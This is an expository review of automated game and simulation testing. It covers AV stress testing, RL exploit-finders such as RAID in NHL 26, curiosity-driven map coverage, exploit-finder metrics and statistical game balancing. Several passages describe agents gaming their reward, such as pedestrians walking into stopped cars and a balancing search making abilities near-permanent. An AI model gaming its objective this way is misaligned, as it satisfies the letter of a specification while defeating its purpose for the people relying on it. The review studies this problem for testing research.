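An agent rewarded for breaking a game or simulation may find ways to break it that nobody cares about. For example, the easiest way to unbalance a wargame is to give one side no units, and the easiest way to make a car hit a pedestrian may be to have the pedestrian run into the car.

Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) ran into this problem in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*. They simulated two self-driving cars approaching a crosswalk with a pedestrian on either side, and asked for 25 failures. In all 25, the front car stopped well before the crosswalk and a pedestrian then moved too close to it. The log-probabilities did not prevent this, presumably because a pedestrian can walk up to a stopped car without moving unusually.

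Rewarding an agent for breaking a game instead of winning it can still lead to specification gaming, because somebody has to define what counts as a break and the agent can exploit a bad definition.

Corso and colleagues tried two remedies. In a simpler scene with one car and one pedestrian, they counted a collision only if the car had broken a set of formal driving rules for more than a chosen fraction of the time. Most of the collisions they found involved improper driving in over a quarter of the steps. In one, sensor errors kept the car from stopping for a pedestrian in front of it. In the scene with two cars, they gave a larger reward to failures whose paths differed from those of earlier failures. In 4 of the 25 results, the car braked too little for a pedestrian, and in 6, one car got too close to the other. In the remaining 15, a pedestrian walked up to a car, as before.

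The term 0.05·D penalizes absurdly strong weapons, and log-probabilities penalize bizarre series of maneuvers. But if every run without a failure scores worse than every run with one, as in adaptive stress testing, the agent will still return an absurd failure when it can't find a sensible one.

A firm limit keeps an agent's behavior plausible by removing some actions altogether. Sitorus and colleagues report that in earlier maritime work, agents that controlled a ship's movements at short intervals tended to chase the tested ship unrealistically. Their own agent could only choose up to five points for each ship to pass through, with turns of at most 30 degrees and no turning back. Fuchs and colleagues gave their hockey attacker the buttons and sticks of an ordinary game controller, let it act only on every fifth frame and smoothed its stick movements, so that a human player could repeat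 whatever it found.

Limits and probabilities are only as accurate as the model used to calculate them. Some of the ACAS X failures required a pilot to swerve suddenly toward another aircraft. Lee and colleagues consider these failures even rarer than their model suggests, because real pilots receive an early traffic warning that the simulator did not include.

Games pose a deeper difficulty because players look for exploits, whereas pilots don't look for collisions. An unlikely sequence of flight maneuvers will probably stay unlikely, but once one player finds a strange trick, thousands can copy it. EURISKO's fleet of 96 ships would have seemed very improbable based on how people normally played, yet it won the tournament. For a competitive game, it therefore makes more sense to ask what a player could do, as Fuchs and colleagues did, than what players usually do.

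Lee and colleagues sorted the near-collisions by hand and discussed the three-aircraft results with the developers. They judged many of the cases too rare to matter in practice. Even a real failure may not be worth fixing. ACAS X could guard against sudden swerves by intervening earlier, but it would then issue more unnecessary alerts. No reward function in these experiments accounted for those extra alerts, so people had to weigh them. Manual review works well for 28 near-collisions but would be slow if the search returned thousands of trivial ones.

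If someone else chooses the changes to a game, the agent can't propose absurd ones. A studio's designers could list 50 updates they are seriously considering, and agents would only play each version and report the win rate. The stress tests already divide the work similarly. In the ship study, the agents chose the courses, but the starting positions and speeds came from a program that the classification society DNV had developed for testing collision-avoidance systems. The drawback is that agents can then find problems only with changes somebody has already thought of.

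## How do learning agents find exploits in commercial games?

Much of the published work on this question comes from Electronic Arts (EA), which makes the *Battlefield* and *NHL* games. Its researchers and their partners first tested single kicks of a ball, then trained agents to explore whole maps, and in 2026 trained agents to find many ways to beat a hockey goalie.

The earliest study, *Semi-Automated Gameplay Analysis by Machine Learning* (Southey, Xiao and colleagues, 2005), looked for "sweet spots" in EA's soccer game *FIFA '99*, maneuvers that let a player score repeatedly with unreasonable ease. It used machine learning to analyze the game, not to train an agent to play it. For corner kicks, the program picked a landing point for the ball, ran the game and recorded whether a teammate scored. After many kicks, it summarized the results as rules, each covering a rectangle of the field,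 and then tried more kicks near the edges of the rectangles to check the boundaries.

The program found a large area around one goalpost where a kick had a more than 40 percent chance of producing a goal. The researchers watched these kicks and saw a nearby defender run away from the ball. EA's Vancouver studio then used the software while developing later *FIFA* games. But this method works only for situations that can be described with a few numbers. A corner kick takes two numbers, and a shot at a goalie takes six, for the positions of the shooter, the goalie and the target. A hockey player who skates, fakes and then shoots makes a long series of decisions, and a program that tests such play needs a policy for making them.

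### Maps with planted faults

Bergdahl and colleagues built four small maps to test learning agents, including the one with the wall that lacked a collision mesh, described earlier. Each agent sensed its surroundings through 12 rays pointing in different directions. It gained reward for moving closer to the goal and lost the same amount for moving away.

A second map had five spots where a player would get stuck. The researchers marked where each agent stood when its time ran out, and the marks clustered at all five. The other two maps, one of which had moving platforms, required agents to jump and climb.

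Early in training, the agents spread out over the whole map, but once fully trained they kept to nearly the shortest route. A tester therefore needs records from all of training, because the fully trained agents may never go near a place where players get stuck.

The setup ran about 30,000 actions per second, which Bergdahl and colleagues equate to 3,000 human players taking ten actions per second each. That comparison overstates how much human testing the agents replace, because the agents learn much more slowly than people. On the map with the missing wall, they needed 88 million frames to reach 80 percent of the maximum reward, while a person could learn such a small map in a few attempts.

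### Rewarding agents for covering a map

Gordillo, Bergdahl and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Playtesting Coverage via Curiosity Driven Reinforcement Learning Agents*, removed the goal and rewarded agents only for going to places that few agents had visited. Their map was 500 meters on each side and 50 meters high, with climbable walls, elevators and series of difficult jumps. They trained a single policy on the combined experience of 320 agents. The reward for reaching a place was

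R = 0.5 · (1 − N/500),

where N is the number of visits that all the agents have made to it. A new place earns almost 0.5, the 250th visit earns 0.25, and the 500th earns nothing. A position counts as a new place if it is more than 5 meters from every place already on the list. With a much smaller distance the list would become too long to search quickly, and with a much larger one the agents would rarely earn a full reward.

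Each episode lasted one minute of game time. The next episode began at a place some agent had already reached, usually one with few visits. Once one agent had climbed onto a roof, others could start there and explore further.

The researchers estimated that the map had about 25,000 reachable places. The agents reached 90 percent of them in around 24 hours. Agents that moved at random but followed the same restart rule reached only the easily accessible areas.

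To spot faults, the researchers drew a boundary around the playable area and saved any path that crossed it at a new point. One saved path went through a section of wall whose collision shape they had removed on purpose. Another exposed a fault they had not planted, in which agents got stuck between two objects until the physics engine threw them into the sky. They also mapped which places the agents could reach from which others, and found a corner where the slope of the walls let agents climb to a platform that players should reach only by elevator.

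The researchers looked for traps by checking where unusually many episodes ended. The agents found every surface that the researchers had designed to freeze a player, as well as a gap that trapped players by accident.

An agent can cover most of a game and still miss faults. The list of places records only position, so the agent gets no extra reward for arriving at a familiar spot with a different weapon or at a higher speed, even if doing so would trigger a bug. The method can also fail when a game has too many bugs. *Bayesian Optimization-based Search for Agent Control in Automated Game Testing* (2025) warns that faults in an unfinished game can disrupt the training of curiosity-driven agents.

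Curiosity also spreads the agent's effort over the entire map, even though a designer may care about only one building. *CCPT* (2022) combines curiosity with imitation. A person demonstrates a route, and the agent earns rewards for exploring close to it. This gives designers more control, but they have to run a separate experiment for each area.

### Moving into production

All of these maps were built for research. *Technical Challenges of Deploying Reinforcement Learning Agents for Game Testing* (Gillberg, Bergdahl and colleagues, 2023) describes what happened when EA added learning agents to the testing of two commercial games, *Battlefield 2042* and the 2023 version of *Dead Space*. EA already tested its games with scripted bots. Testing the 601 features of an earlier game, *Battlefield V*, by hand would take about half a million hours, or 300 work-years.

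The researchers kept the scripted bots and replaced only the parts that were hard to script. In *Battlefield 2042*, that part was flying a helicopter. Even expert players found this difficult before release, and it changed whenever developers adjusted the flight physics. In *Dead Space*, it was floating in zero gravity. A bot in *Battlefield 2042* would walk to a helicopter under its usual script, and a trained neural network would then fly it.

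The team trained its agents on simplified maps. It could run 250 agents at once in *Battlefield 2042* but only 7 in *Dead Space*, which is a single-player game. When the team ran the helicopter simulation faster than normal, parked helicopters fell through the ground. The team advises other studios to train on a stable copy of the game and to expect to retrain as the game changes.

Gillberg and colleagues conclude that learning agents can work in production but are hard to introduce. They do not report how many faults the agents found. EA has continued to use learning agents, and *Augmenting Game AI with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) confirms that they have tested releases in the *Battlefield* series.

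### Finding many ways to beat a goalie

Fuchs and colleagues studied a problem much like the shot on goal in *FIFA '99*. Their attacker faces the goalie in *NHL 26* with no other players on the ice.

The agent plays within the human limits described earlier. It uses two controller sticks to skate and move the hockey stick, and five buttons to perform dekes, which are fake moves meant to draw the goalie out of position. It can press only one of these buttons at a time. The software smooths the movements of the controller sticks with a factor of 0.2. Under the usual definition, a stick pushed from the center all the way to one side moves 20 percent of the way at the first step, 36 percent by the second and 49 percent by the third.

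The agent's inputs are the position, speed and orientation of the puck, net and goalie, along with its own last eight actions. It receives a reward for each goal and, to make learning easier, smaller rewards for moving the puck closer to the net and for taking shots that the game rates as likely to score.

#### The algorithm

The researchers call their method Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery, or RAID. It trains one agent after another and removes the reward for any strategy that an earlier agent has already found, which is known as reward masking. A strategy z consists of a type of shot, such as a backhand, and the puck's position just before the shot. The user chooses the number of agents, N, and may supply a list Z of strategies to exclude from the start. For each agent i from 1 to N, the program does the following:

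1. It sets the reward. If z is not similar to any strategy in Z, then rᵢ(z) = r_base(z), the ordinary reward described above. Otherwise rᵢ(z) = 0.
2. It creates a new agent with random settings, so nothing carries over from the previous agent's training.
3. It trains the agent until it scores on 90 percent of its attempts or has not improved for 50,000 steps.
4. It takes the best version of the agent and lets it score 100 goals. The average shot position and the most common shot type become the agent's strategy, zᵢ.
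5. It adds zᵢ to Z, unless the agent scored on fewer than 10 percent of its attempts.

Two strategies are similar if they use the same type of shot from positions no more than 2 meters apart. Suppose the first agent learns a backhand from one spot. A later agent earns nothing for a backhand taken 1.5 meters from that spot, but it can earn the full reward for a backhand 2.5 meters away or a snap shot from the same spot.

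RAID is a quality diversity method, meaning that it searches for a collection of solutions that all perform well and differ from one another. Some quality diversity methods train the whole collection at once, which can make training unstable because each policy has to differ from others that are still changing. RAID keeps the list of excluded strategies fixed while each agent trains. Playtesters can also adjust the rule, for example by changing 2 meters to 4, without knowing reinforcement learning. Training takes longer, though, because the agents cannot train in parallel.

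#### What it found

The 20 agents mentioned earlier found only two patterns with the ordinary reward, and each trained for between 16 and 152 minutes. RAID found both patterns and eight more with ten agents. That run took 14 hours and a longer one with 30 agents took 48 hours, all on a single PC with an Nvidia GeForce RTX 4090 graphics card and an AMD Ryzen Threadripper PRO 7975WX processor.

Although the similarity rule is based only on the shot, the agents also learned different ways to set it up. Two of them shot from almost the same position but skated in from opposite sides, one taking a backhand and the other a snap shot.

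New strategies became harder to find as the list grew. In the longer experiment, the first 10 agents all passed the 10 percent threshold, but only 3 of the last 11 did, and the researchers stopped the experiment there. Overall, 19 of the 30 agents passed, about one for every two and a half hours of computing.

The researchers' software at first overlooked goals scored without a shot, so later agents could still earn rewards with the same trick. If there was no shot, the corrected version uses the puck's last position before the goal.

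The averaging in step 4 can also fail to exclude a strategy. One agent had learned to shoot from two places, depending on where it started, and it took about a third of its shots more than 2 meters from the average position. In an extreme case, if an agent split its shots evenly between two spots 5 meters apart, the average would lie 2.5 meters from each, and the rule would exclude neither. Fuchs and colleagues suggest grouping the shots into clusters instead.

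#### How strong is the evidence?

The best evidence for RAID is that six of the strategies from its first run matched exploits that human playtesters had already found. The researchers were using an outdated version of the game that still had these exploits. This was a fair test of whether the method can find real faults, because the people who judged the exploits had found them independently. The matches also show that the controller limits were realistic for those six strategies, because people had already carried them out.

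The paper does not report how many exploits the playtesters knew about, so the six that RAID found could be all of them or a small share. It also does not report any exploit that was new to the development team. The researchers withhold which strategies matched known exploits so that players can't use them, but this also prevents outsiders from checking the matches. The other strategies may be exploits or legitimate hockey, and a playtester has to decide which.

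RAID also can't confirm that a repair has worked. Each of the two experiments found a strategy that the other missed, so a new run may miss by chance an exploit that still exists. Running the old agent against the new goalie is also inconclusive, because a small change in the goalie's behavior can make the agent fail even when the exploit is still possible. The ship-collision agent described earlier had the same weakness. Playtesters therefore have to reproduce the exploit by hand to see whether it still works.

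### Tree search and player personas

EA's agents learn a policy before testing begins. A tree search needs no training, so it can start on a new version of a game at once. *Automated Video Game Testing Using Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Arıyürek, 2022) compared both approaches with human testers. Arıyürek planted 45 faults in three small grid games, for example by deleting a rule so that the player could walk through one wall and finish without the key. Fifteen volunteers tested the games, and a program checked every recorded move against the intended rules.

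Arıyürek gave the agents testing goals from two sources. Some goals, such as "put out the fire, take the key, open the door," came from a chart of the game's story, with added attempts at things that should fail, like walking into walls. An algorithm produced the others by inferring what each volunteer had been trying to test from their recorded moves. Another agent simply played to win.

| Tester | Faults found, smallest game (%) | Middle game (%) | Largest game (%) |
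|---|---|---|---|
| All volunteers combined | 90 | 100 | 90 |
| Average volunteer | 43–56 | 30–46 | 27–44 |
| Reinforcement learning, goals from the story chart | 100 | 76 | 70 |
| Reinforcement learning, goals inferred from people | 100 | 90 | 70 |
| Tree search, goals from the story chart | 90–96 | 61–74 | 50–66 |
| Tree search, goals inferred from people | 94–100 | 77–82 | 76–94 |
| Reinforcement learning, playing to win | 30 | 43 | 10 |

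The ranges are 95 percent confidence intervals. The tree search shown here had 0.3 seconds per move and reused its earlier calculations. In the smallest and largest games, the agent that played to win found the fewest faults in the table. In the smallest game, it finished in at most 15 moves, while human testers often made more than 100.

Reinforcement learning did better with goals from the story chart, while tree search did better in the largest game when it used goals inferred from people. Tree search also behaves somewhat randomly, so repeated runs can find different faults. It once found a false wall that the volunteer it was imitating had never touched. But it has to simulate the game many times before each move, and Arıyürek considers it a poor choice for 3D games.

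On average, each volunteer found half of the faults or fewer, but together they found nearly all of them, which shows how much variety matters. Personas are meant to reproduce some of this variety by rewarding agents for different styles of play. A "monster killer," for example, earns points for kills, and a "treasure collector" for treasure.

In one of Arıyürek's levels, the simplest personas were almost useless because they all behaved the same way. An exit was four squares from the start, and the killer, the collector and a "completionist" meant to do everything each killed one monster, took one treasure and left. He then gave each persona a sequence of goals, such as collecting half the treasure before looking for an exit. With these goals, the collector took four treasures, and the completionist killed five monsters and took eight treasures. Adding a curiosity reward to the simple personas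 also made them behave differently, so part of the problem was that they had not explored enough.

Designers can use personas to see how different players would fare in a level. In a level of the shooting game *Doom*, the treasure collector persona died in 19 percent of 1,000 games and the monster killer persona in none, which suggests that avoiding fights there is dangerous. But an exploit may not fit any play style that someone thought to define.

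Arıyürek also developed a method, similar to RAID, that rewards an agent for visiting unfamiliar places and penalizes it for following an earlier path. In another *Doom* level, the shorter of two routes to the exit had a value of 0.80 and the longer one 0.68. After one agent had learned the shorter route, its value fell to 0.51 and the longer route's rose to 0.78, so a new agent took the longer one. Because he capped the total penalty, an agent could still repeat a familiar route that was much better than the others. RAID avoids this by removing the reward entirely.

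### How to score an exploit-finder

Planted faults make it possible to measure what a tool misses. Maniar and Banatt (2026), in *Off-the-Shelf Autonomous Agents for Game Playtesting*, do this for testers based on language models. The researchers, who work at the game company Riot Games, prepared 48 quests in two versions, one with a planted fault and one without. Another language model, with access to the game's code and the list of planted faults, judged each report. The main measures are

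recall = planted faults found / all planted faults

precision = reports of real faults / all reports

false-discovery rate = false reports / all reports.

Real faults that nobody planted count as correct reports in precision, but they are left out of recall because nobody knows how many exist. The versions without planted faults show whether a tester reports problems that aren't there. A tester that reported a fault in every quest might have high recall, but its false-discovery rate would also be high.

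Two of the tested models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, each found 31 of the 48 planted faults, a recall of 65 percent. A studio comparing them by recall alone would miss that 6 of Argon's 56 reports were false, while none of Astra's 67 were.

*GBQA* (2026), a benchmark with 124 planted faults in 30 games, uses recall as its main score, on the grounds that an undetected fault may reach players while human reviewers can quickly discard a false report. That is reasonable for a crash, which anyone can confirm in a moment, but less convincing for an exploit in a hockey game, where a playtester may have to practice a maneuver before judging it.

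Planted faults are also limited to the kinds that the people planting them thought of. Known exploits, like the six in *NHL 26*, are real, but they favor tools that search in the same places as people. If there are complete lists of what playtesters and a tool each found, the overlap can help estimate how many exploits both missed. Suppose playtesters know of 12 exploits and a tool finds 10, including 6 of the same ones. The tool has found half of the testers' exploits, so it may have found about half of all exploits, which would make a total of 20. Since the two lists together contain 16, about 4 would remain. Ecologists estimate animal populations in this way. The estimate is too low if some exploits are hard for both people and software to find, which is likely.

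Studios want to save testers' time, so they have to count all the work a tool requires, including setup and review. Suppose testers would need 40 hours to find a set of faults by hand. A tool that takes 10 hours to set up and returns 60 candidates, each needing 20 minutes of review, would take 30 hours in total and save 10. If it returned 120 candidates, it would take 50 hours, which is 10 more than manual testing.

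Published figures rarely include all the human work involved. De Mesentier Silva, Borovikov and colleagues (2018) report in *Exploring Gameplay With AI Agents* that their agent played in minutes what would take testers days, and that its findings led to design changes in *The Sims Mobile*. But the agent played a separate, simplified copy of the game's mechanics, which somebody had to build first. Fuchs and colleagues say that playtesters had found similar exploits in sessions lasting hours, but they do not compare those hours with the time people spent setting up RAID and reviewing its results.

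## How can software tell that a game is unbalanced?

The simplest test is to have two equally skilled agents play each other many times and count the wins. In a game with two fixed sides, such as chess, a win rate far from 50 percent shows that one side has an advantage. But many games let players choose a character, a weapon or an army before they start. The software then has to compare every option with every other one, and averaging the results can hide a serious imbalance.

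### Matchups and equilibrium

Suppose a fighting game has three characters, A, B and C, and two equally skilled players each pick one in secret. At first, A beats B in 60 percent of games, B beats C in 60 percent and C beats A in 60 percent. The developers then strengthen A so that it wins 55 percent of its games against C instead of 40 percent. The other matchups stay the same.

| Character | Wins against A (%) | Wins against B (%) | Wins against C (%) | Average against the other two (%) | Share at equilibrium |
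|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, original game | 50 | 60 | 40 | 50 | 1/3 |
| B, original game | 40 | 50 | 60 | 50 | 1/3 |
| C, original game | 60 | 40 | 50 | 50 | 1/3 |
| A, after the change | 50 | 60 | 55 | 57.5 | 1 |
| B, after the change | 40 | 50 | 60 | 50 | 0 |
| C, after the change | 45 | 40 | 50 | 42.5 | 0 |

An equilibrium is a pair of strategies, one for each player, where neither player can do better by changing only their own. In the original game's equilibrium, both players choose at random, picking each character a third of the time. Every character wins exactly half its games against such an opponent, so neither player gains by favoring one. If a player picked A more often, the opponent would have a reason to pick C.

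After the change, A beats both other characters, and the only equilibrium is for both players to pick A every time. One option dominates another if it does better whatever the opponent chooses. A now dominates C because it wins 50 percent of games against A, 60 percent against B and 55 percent against C, while C wins 45, 40 and 50 percent. A doesn't dominate B, because B is still the best choice against C. But once players stop choosing C, A does better than B against both remaining characters.

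B's average is 50 percent in both versions. A developer who checked only the averages would notice that A had become too strong and C too weak, but would think B was fine, even though good players no longer have any reason to choose it.

Smaller changes can have odd effects too. If the developers only reduce A's disadvantage, so that C beats it in 55 percent of games instead of 60, the equilibrium shares become 40 percent for A, 20 for B and 40 for C. This is because A now breaks even only when opponents play C twice as often as B. B's share has fallen from a third to a fifth even though the developers didn't change B, and C's share has risen even though its average win rate against the other two has dropped to 47.5 percent.

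*Balancing Zero-Sum Games with One Variable per Strategy* (Liu and Marschner, 2017) uses the equilibrium as the standard of balance. It gives each strategy one adjustable number and calculates values that make every strategy worth using. The original fighting game meets this standard, although every matchup between different characters favors one side. Some designers want uneven matchups because they reward players who guess what their opponent will choose.

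### How many games are enough?

In practice, the software has to estimate each number in the table from a limited number of games. If the true win rate is p and the agents play n independent games, the standard error, which is the typical size of the mistake, is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

For an even matchup and 1,000 games, the standard error of the win rate is about 1.6 percentage points. Roughly 95 percent of estimates fall within two standard errors of the true rate, so an even matchup can easily produce a measured win rate of 47 or 53 percent.

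Distinguishing a 52 percent win rate from an even one takes about 4,900 games. With that many, a standard test raises a false alarm for 5 percent of even matchups and detects 80 percent of those with a true win rate of 52 percent. Halving the difference from 50 percent quadruples the number of games needed, so detecting a 51 percent win rate takes about 19,600. A game with 20 characters has 190 matchups, so testing them all at 4,900 games each would take 931,000 games. Even if every matchup were even, the test would flag nine or ten of them by chance.

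Many studies use far fewer games. *Simulation-Driven Balancing of Competitive Game Levels with Reinforcement Learning* (Rupp, Eberhardinger and Eckert, 2025) trained an agent to balance maps of 6 by 6 tiles. Two players compete on each map to collect five units of food or to survive longer. The agent swaps two tiles at a time. After each swap, two copies of a scripted player play 14 games, and the agent earns a reward if the win rate has moved closer to 50 percent. If the games split 7 to 7, it gets a bonus and stops.

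The agent balanced 68.0 percent of the maps that had started out uneven. A simpler method, which made random swaps and undid any that made the balance worse, balanced 59.6 percent. The agents favored swapping food tiles with stone tiles, which can block a player's path, so the placement of these tiles may matter on these maps.

But 14 games are too few to show that a map is even. The standard error of the win rate is about 13 percentage points. If the games are independent and have no draws, an even map splits 7 to 7 only 21 percent of the time, and a map on which one player wins 60 percent of games does so 16 percent of the time. The 68 percent therefore probably includes many maps that favor one player. Rupp and colleagues chose 14 because two further games barely changed the running average. But any running average changes less as more games are added, and it can still be some distance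 from the true value.

Searching through many versions of a game makes the problem worse, because the version that looks most even often does so by chance. *RuleSmith* (2026) describes a system in which two language models play a small strategy game while a search program adjusts 12 numbers in its rules. One search ended with rules that had looked perfectly balanced, but in 300 new games one side won 57.7 percent. The solution is to test the chosen version on games that were not used to choose it.

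### Taking an option away

Jaffe (2013) points out in *Understanding Game Balance with Quantitative Methods* that designers can be misled when they judge an option by how often players use it, as they often do. Chess players move their knights far more often than their kings, but a player who could not move the king would be in serious trouble. Usage data from agents can also mislead because agents may favor one of several equally good strategies for no important reason.

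Jaffe and his colleagues proposed restricted play. They forbid one player to use an option and measure how often that player still wins against an unrestricted opponent who knows about the ban and exploits it. The more the ban lowers the player's win rate, the more important the option is.

This method finds the problem with B that the averages don't show. In the original fighting game, a player who can't choose A does best by picking B two-thirds of the time and C one-third, and wins 46.7 percent of games. By symmetry, banning B or C instead lowers the win rate by the same amount. After the change, a player without A wins only 43.3 percent, while a player without B or without C still wins 50 percent, so neither B nor C adds anything to a player's chances.

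An option can be strong even if a player banned from using it still wins 50 percent of the time. If a game has two identical, very strong characters, banning either one has no effect on the win rate because the player can use the other. Testers would have to ban both at once to see how strong they are.

Jaffe tried the method on *Monsters Divided*, a card game his laboratory developed to teach fractions to schoolchildren. Each player has a red, a green and a blue monster card, each with a fraction on it. Players also have power cards that change the fractions. The colors decide whether the highest fraction, the lowest or the one closest to a half wins the round. The designers wanted all three monsters to be about equally useful, and the software calculated perfect play for each set of power cards they considered.

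With a card that added 1/2, players who never used the green monster won 13.5 percent of games, compared with 7.4 percent for those who never used blue and 7.8 percent for those who never used red. Avoiding green reduced a player's wins the least, so green was too weak. With a card that added 2 instead, all three win rates were about 10.8 percent. Another version had a card that multiplied a fraction by 2/3. Players who never used it on their own monster still won 47.4 percent of games, so that use of the card was almost worthless.

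The team also restricted how well a player could choose moves. A player moving at random won 8.0 percent of games in one version, which the designers considered too many, and 3.3 percent in another, which they accepted. A "greedy" player, who looked only one step ahead, won 3.4 percent in a third version, which they thought punished simple play too harshly. The designers based these judgments on their goals for the game and their experience with the tool, not on a formula.

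The designers went through about twenty versions of the game before they had one worth giving to human testers. The calculation was possible because the game is very small. For larger games, Jaffe proposed using tree search instead.

### Tuning a game toward a target

Software that can measure a table of matchups can also try to produce the table a designer wants. Hernandez, Gbadamosi and colleagues (2020) did this in *Metagame Autobalancing for Competitive Multiplayer Games* for *Workshop Warfare*, a game in which two robots fight on a 5-by-5 grid. There are three types of robot, armed with a blowtorch, a nail gun or saw blades. Sixteen numbers, such as health, speed and damage, determine how they perform.

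The designer first writes down a target win rate for each matchup. The program then repeats these steps:

1. It picks values for the 16 numbers.
2. Tree-search agents play 50 games of each matchup.
3. It calculates the mean squared difference between the measured win rates and the targets.
4. It uses all the results so far to choose the next values.

The researchers ran 260 rounds for each of two targets. The first was three even matchups, and the second was a cycle in which each robot beats one rival 70 percent of the time and loses to the other equally often.

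| Matchup | Even target (%) | Result (%) | Cycle target (%) | Result (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saw against torch | 50 | 50 | 70 | 68 |
| Saw against nail gun | 50 | 64 | 30 | 36 |
| Torch against nail gun | 50 | 52 | 70 | 69 |

The cycle came out fairly close to its target. In the version meant to be even, the saw robot beat the nail-gun robot 64 percent of the time, which Hernandez and colleagues call unsatisfactory. With 50 games per matchup, the standard error is about 7 percentage points, so the good results are uncertain too.

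The search also met its target in ways a designer might not want. In the even version, one or two hits destroyed any robot, so fights were short. The saw robot could reuse its special ability after three units of time, but each use lasted six, so the ability was almost permanent. This is specification gaming by a search that can rewrite the rules, because the designer had specified only win rates, not how the fights should feel.

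Each experiment took about 96 hours on ordinary computers, including about 40 hours in which the search found no improvement. With 4,900 games per matchup instead of 50, each experiment would take 98 times as long, or more than a year. A sensible compromise is to search with few games per matchup, then use the remaining computing time to test the best candidates in more games.

### Finding where balance fails

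Developers of a game that has already been released usually want to know how far they can change its current numbers before something goes wrong, rather than get a completely new set. *League of Legends*, for example, gets a balance update about every two weeks.

Mukai, Kato and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Balance Break?*, treat detecting imbalance as a search for a boundary. If developers accept win rates between 40 and 60 percent, for example, their program, BBExplorer, looks for settings where a character wins almost exactly 60 percent of games, because any further increase would make the character too strong. Unlike the objective |w − 0.5| − 0.05·D, this method needs no weight for the size of a change.

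In one test, the program adjusted a character's attack, speed and defense in a simple turn-based game. It raised and lowered each number separately, which gave six candidates. It played 200 games with each, then 2,000 more with the one that seemed closest to 60 percent, which became the new starting point. If the result was within 1 point of 60, the search ended. Otherwise the program made its steps 10 percent smaller and tried again. Each round took 3,200 games, compared with 12,000 if it had played 2,000 with every candidate.

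BBExplorer reached the boundary from all 30 starting points, while random sampling succeeded from 6.7 percent of them. BBExplorer also worked on *Generals*, a real-time strategy game, though less reliably. With five numbers to adjust, it succeeded in 50 percent of attempts, compared with 1.7 percent for random sampling and 6.7 percent for a version whose steps did not shrink. Attempts took about 9,000 games on average.

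Mukai and colleagues compared BBExplorer with random sampling, which is easy to beat, but not with the more sophisticated searches that other balancing studies use. BBExplorer changes one number at a time, so it can miss a boundary that appears only when two numbers change together.

In *Generals*, the program judged its final candidates on 200 games each. That gives a standard error of about 3.5 points, so it could not reliably establish that a setting was within 1 point of 60 percent. When the researchers played 5,000 games on each of the 15 settings it had found, the win rates averaged 1.4 points higher than the original estimates, and the differences had a standard deviation of 2.7 points. A developer should therefore leave some margin before the boundary.

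After the search, developers can keep the boundary settings and rerun them with each update. If a setting that used to give 60 percent now gives 70, the update has affected the balance, perhaps through a part of the game that nobody meant to change.

### Predicting how players will adapt

A change to one character affects the others because players switch characters in response. If developers ban a popular character, those that used to lose to it may become popular, followed by the characters that beat them. Players call the set of popular options and strategies the metagame, or "meta."

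Saravanan and Guzdial (2024), in *A Framework for Predicting the Impact of Game Balance Changes*, tried to predict such shifts in *Pokémon Showdown*, an online simulator in which players fight with teams of up to six creatures. The community that runs its main competitions sometimes bans a creature it considers too strong. Saravanan and Guzdial used data from the three months before each of four past bans to predict the 40 most popular creatures in the three months after it.

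One part of the software built teams, and the other played 450,000 battles with them, which took 8 to 14 hours per ban. The team builder favored popular creatures with high basic statistics. It updated its popularity figures every 1,000 battles, so its choices could shift over time.

The software correctly predicted 39, 40, 38 and 37 of the 40 creatures in the four cases. A naive forecast that removed the banned creature and moved everything below it up one place did almost as well, with 38, 39, 37 and 37. The software predicted the total amount of movement in the rankings more accurately than the naive forecast did, but it could not predict which creatures would rise or fall. The correlation between predicted and actual changes in rank was between −0.15 and 0.19, and none of these values was statistically distinguishable from zero.

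The design may explain part of this failure. The formula for choosing a team uses popularity and a fixed measure of strength, but not which teams won, so the team builder does not respond when a creature starts winning because the one that best counters it is banned. This would also explain why two battle agents of different skill gave almost the same forecasts. The battle agents also did not learn new tactics after a ban, whereas real players change both their teams and their tactics.

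### Balance depends on who is playing

The main objection to all these methods is that their results depend on how well the agents play, as well as on the game itself. Suppose the strengthened character A beats C only with a difficult combo that the test agents never learn. Agents playing A will still lose to C in 60 percent of games, and the software will report the same balanced table as for the original game. Once a player works out the combo and others copy it, A will dominate. An agent with perfect reactions can also make a character look overpowered when hardly anyone can control it that well.

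People's results also vary with skill. According to Jaffe, beginners in *Street Fighter* struggle with special attacks that require a precise series of movements, so they do better with characters whose special attacks mostly involve holding one direction. Experts find those characters weaker. Jaffe also worked on the fighting game *PlayStation All-Stars Battle Royale*, where weak players picked one particular character in 14 percent of games and skilled players in less than 0.5 percent. That character's win rate fell as players got better, which a single figure for all players would not have shown.

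*RuleSmith* used a large and a small version of the same language model to play a game with two sides, Empire and Nomads. It tuned the rules with the large model playing Empire and the small one playing Nomads, and reached a result of 52 to 48. When the models swapped sides, the same rules gave 6 to 94.

This comparison exaggerates the problem for anyone who wants balance at equal skill. The search had made Nomads stronger to compensate for a weaker player, so assigning them the better player gave that side two advantages. Rules tuned for two large models produced a result of 51 to 49 with those models and 53 to 47 with two small ones. Rules tuned for two small models produced 48 to 52 with those models and 55 to 45 with two large ones. With 100 games in each test, differences this small could be due to chance.

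Rupp and colleagues suggest that a studio could use this effect by pairing a strong agent with a weak one to design a map on which an adult and a child each have a fair chance.

An agent trained on the old rules keeps acting as it did before when the rules change, as the ship-collision agent did when the other ship began turning the opposite way. A small change to a weapon can likewise make the weapon look useless until the agents learn to aim it differently.

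#### Replies and their cost

Tree search needs no training, so it avoids outdated habits. Its skill is also easy to adjust, since it usually plays better with more time to search. Hernandez and colleagues note that developers could use this to balance a game for several skill levels.

Jaffe suggested matching the search agent's skill to a real person's. A designer chooses a typical player, and the software adjusts the agent's thinking time until the agent and that player each win half their games. The agent then plays thousands of games in the player's place. This assumes that if the two are equally skilled in the current version of the game, they will be equally skilled in the next. The agent may also play in a different style from the player. The tree-search agents in *Workshop Warfare*, for example, tended to attack wildly at the start and become very defensive later.

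Another reply is to test the finished rules with different players. *RuleSmith* reports that rules tuned with one family of language models stayed within 2 percentage points of even when another family played. Three people then played 120 games against the models and won 103, so the models were much weaker players and might well have missed strong strategies. Even so, Empire won 45.0 percent of the games against the small model, 43.3 percent against the large one, and 53.3 percent of the games between people. These results are consistent with a balanced game, but each comes from only 60 games, which leaves a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way.

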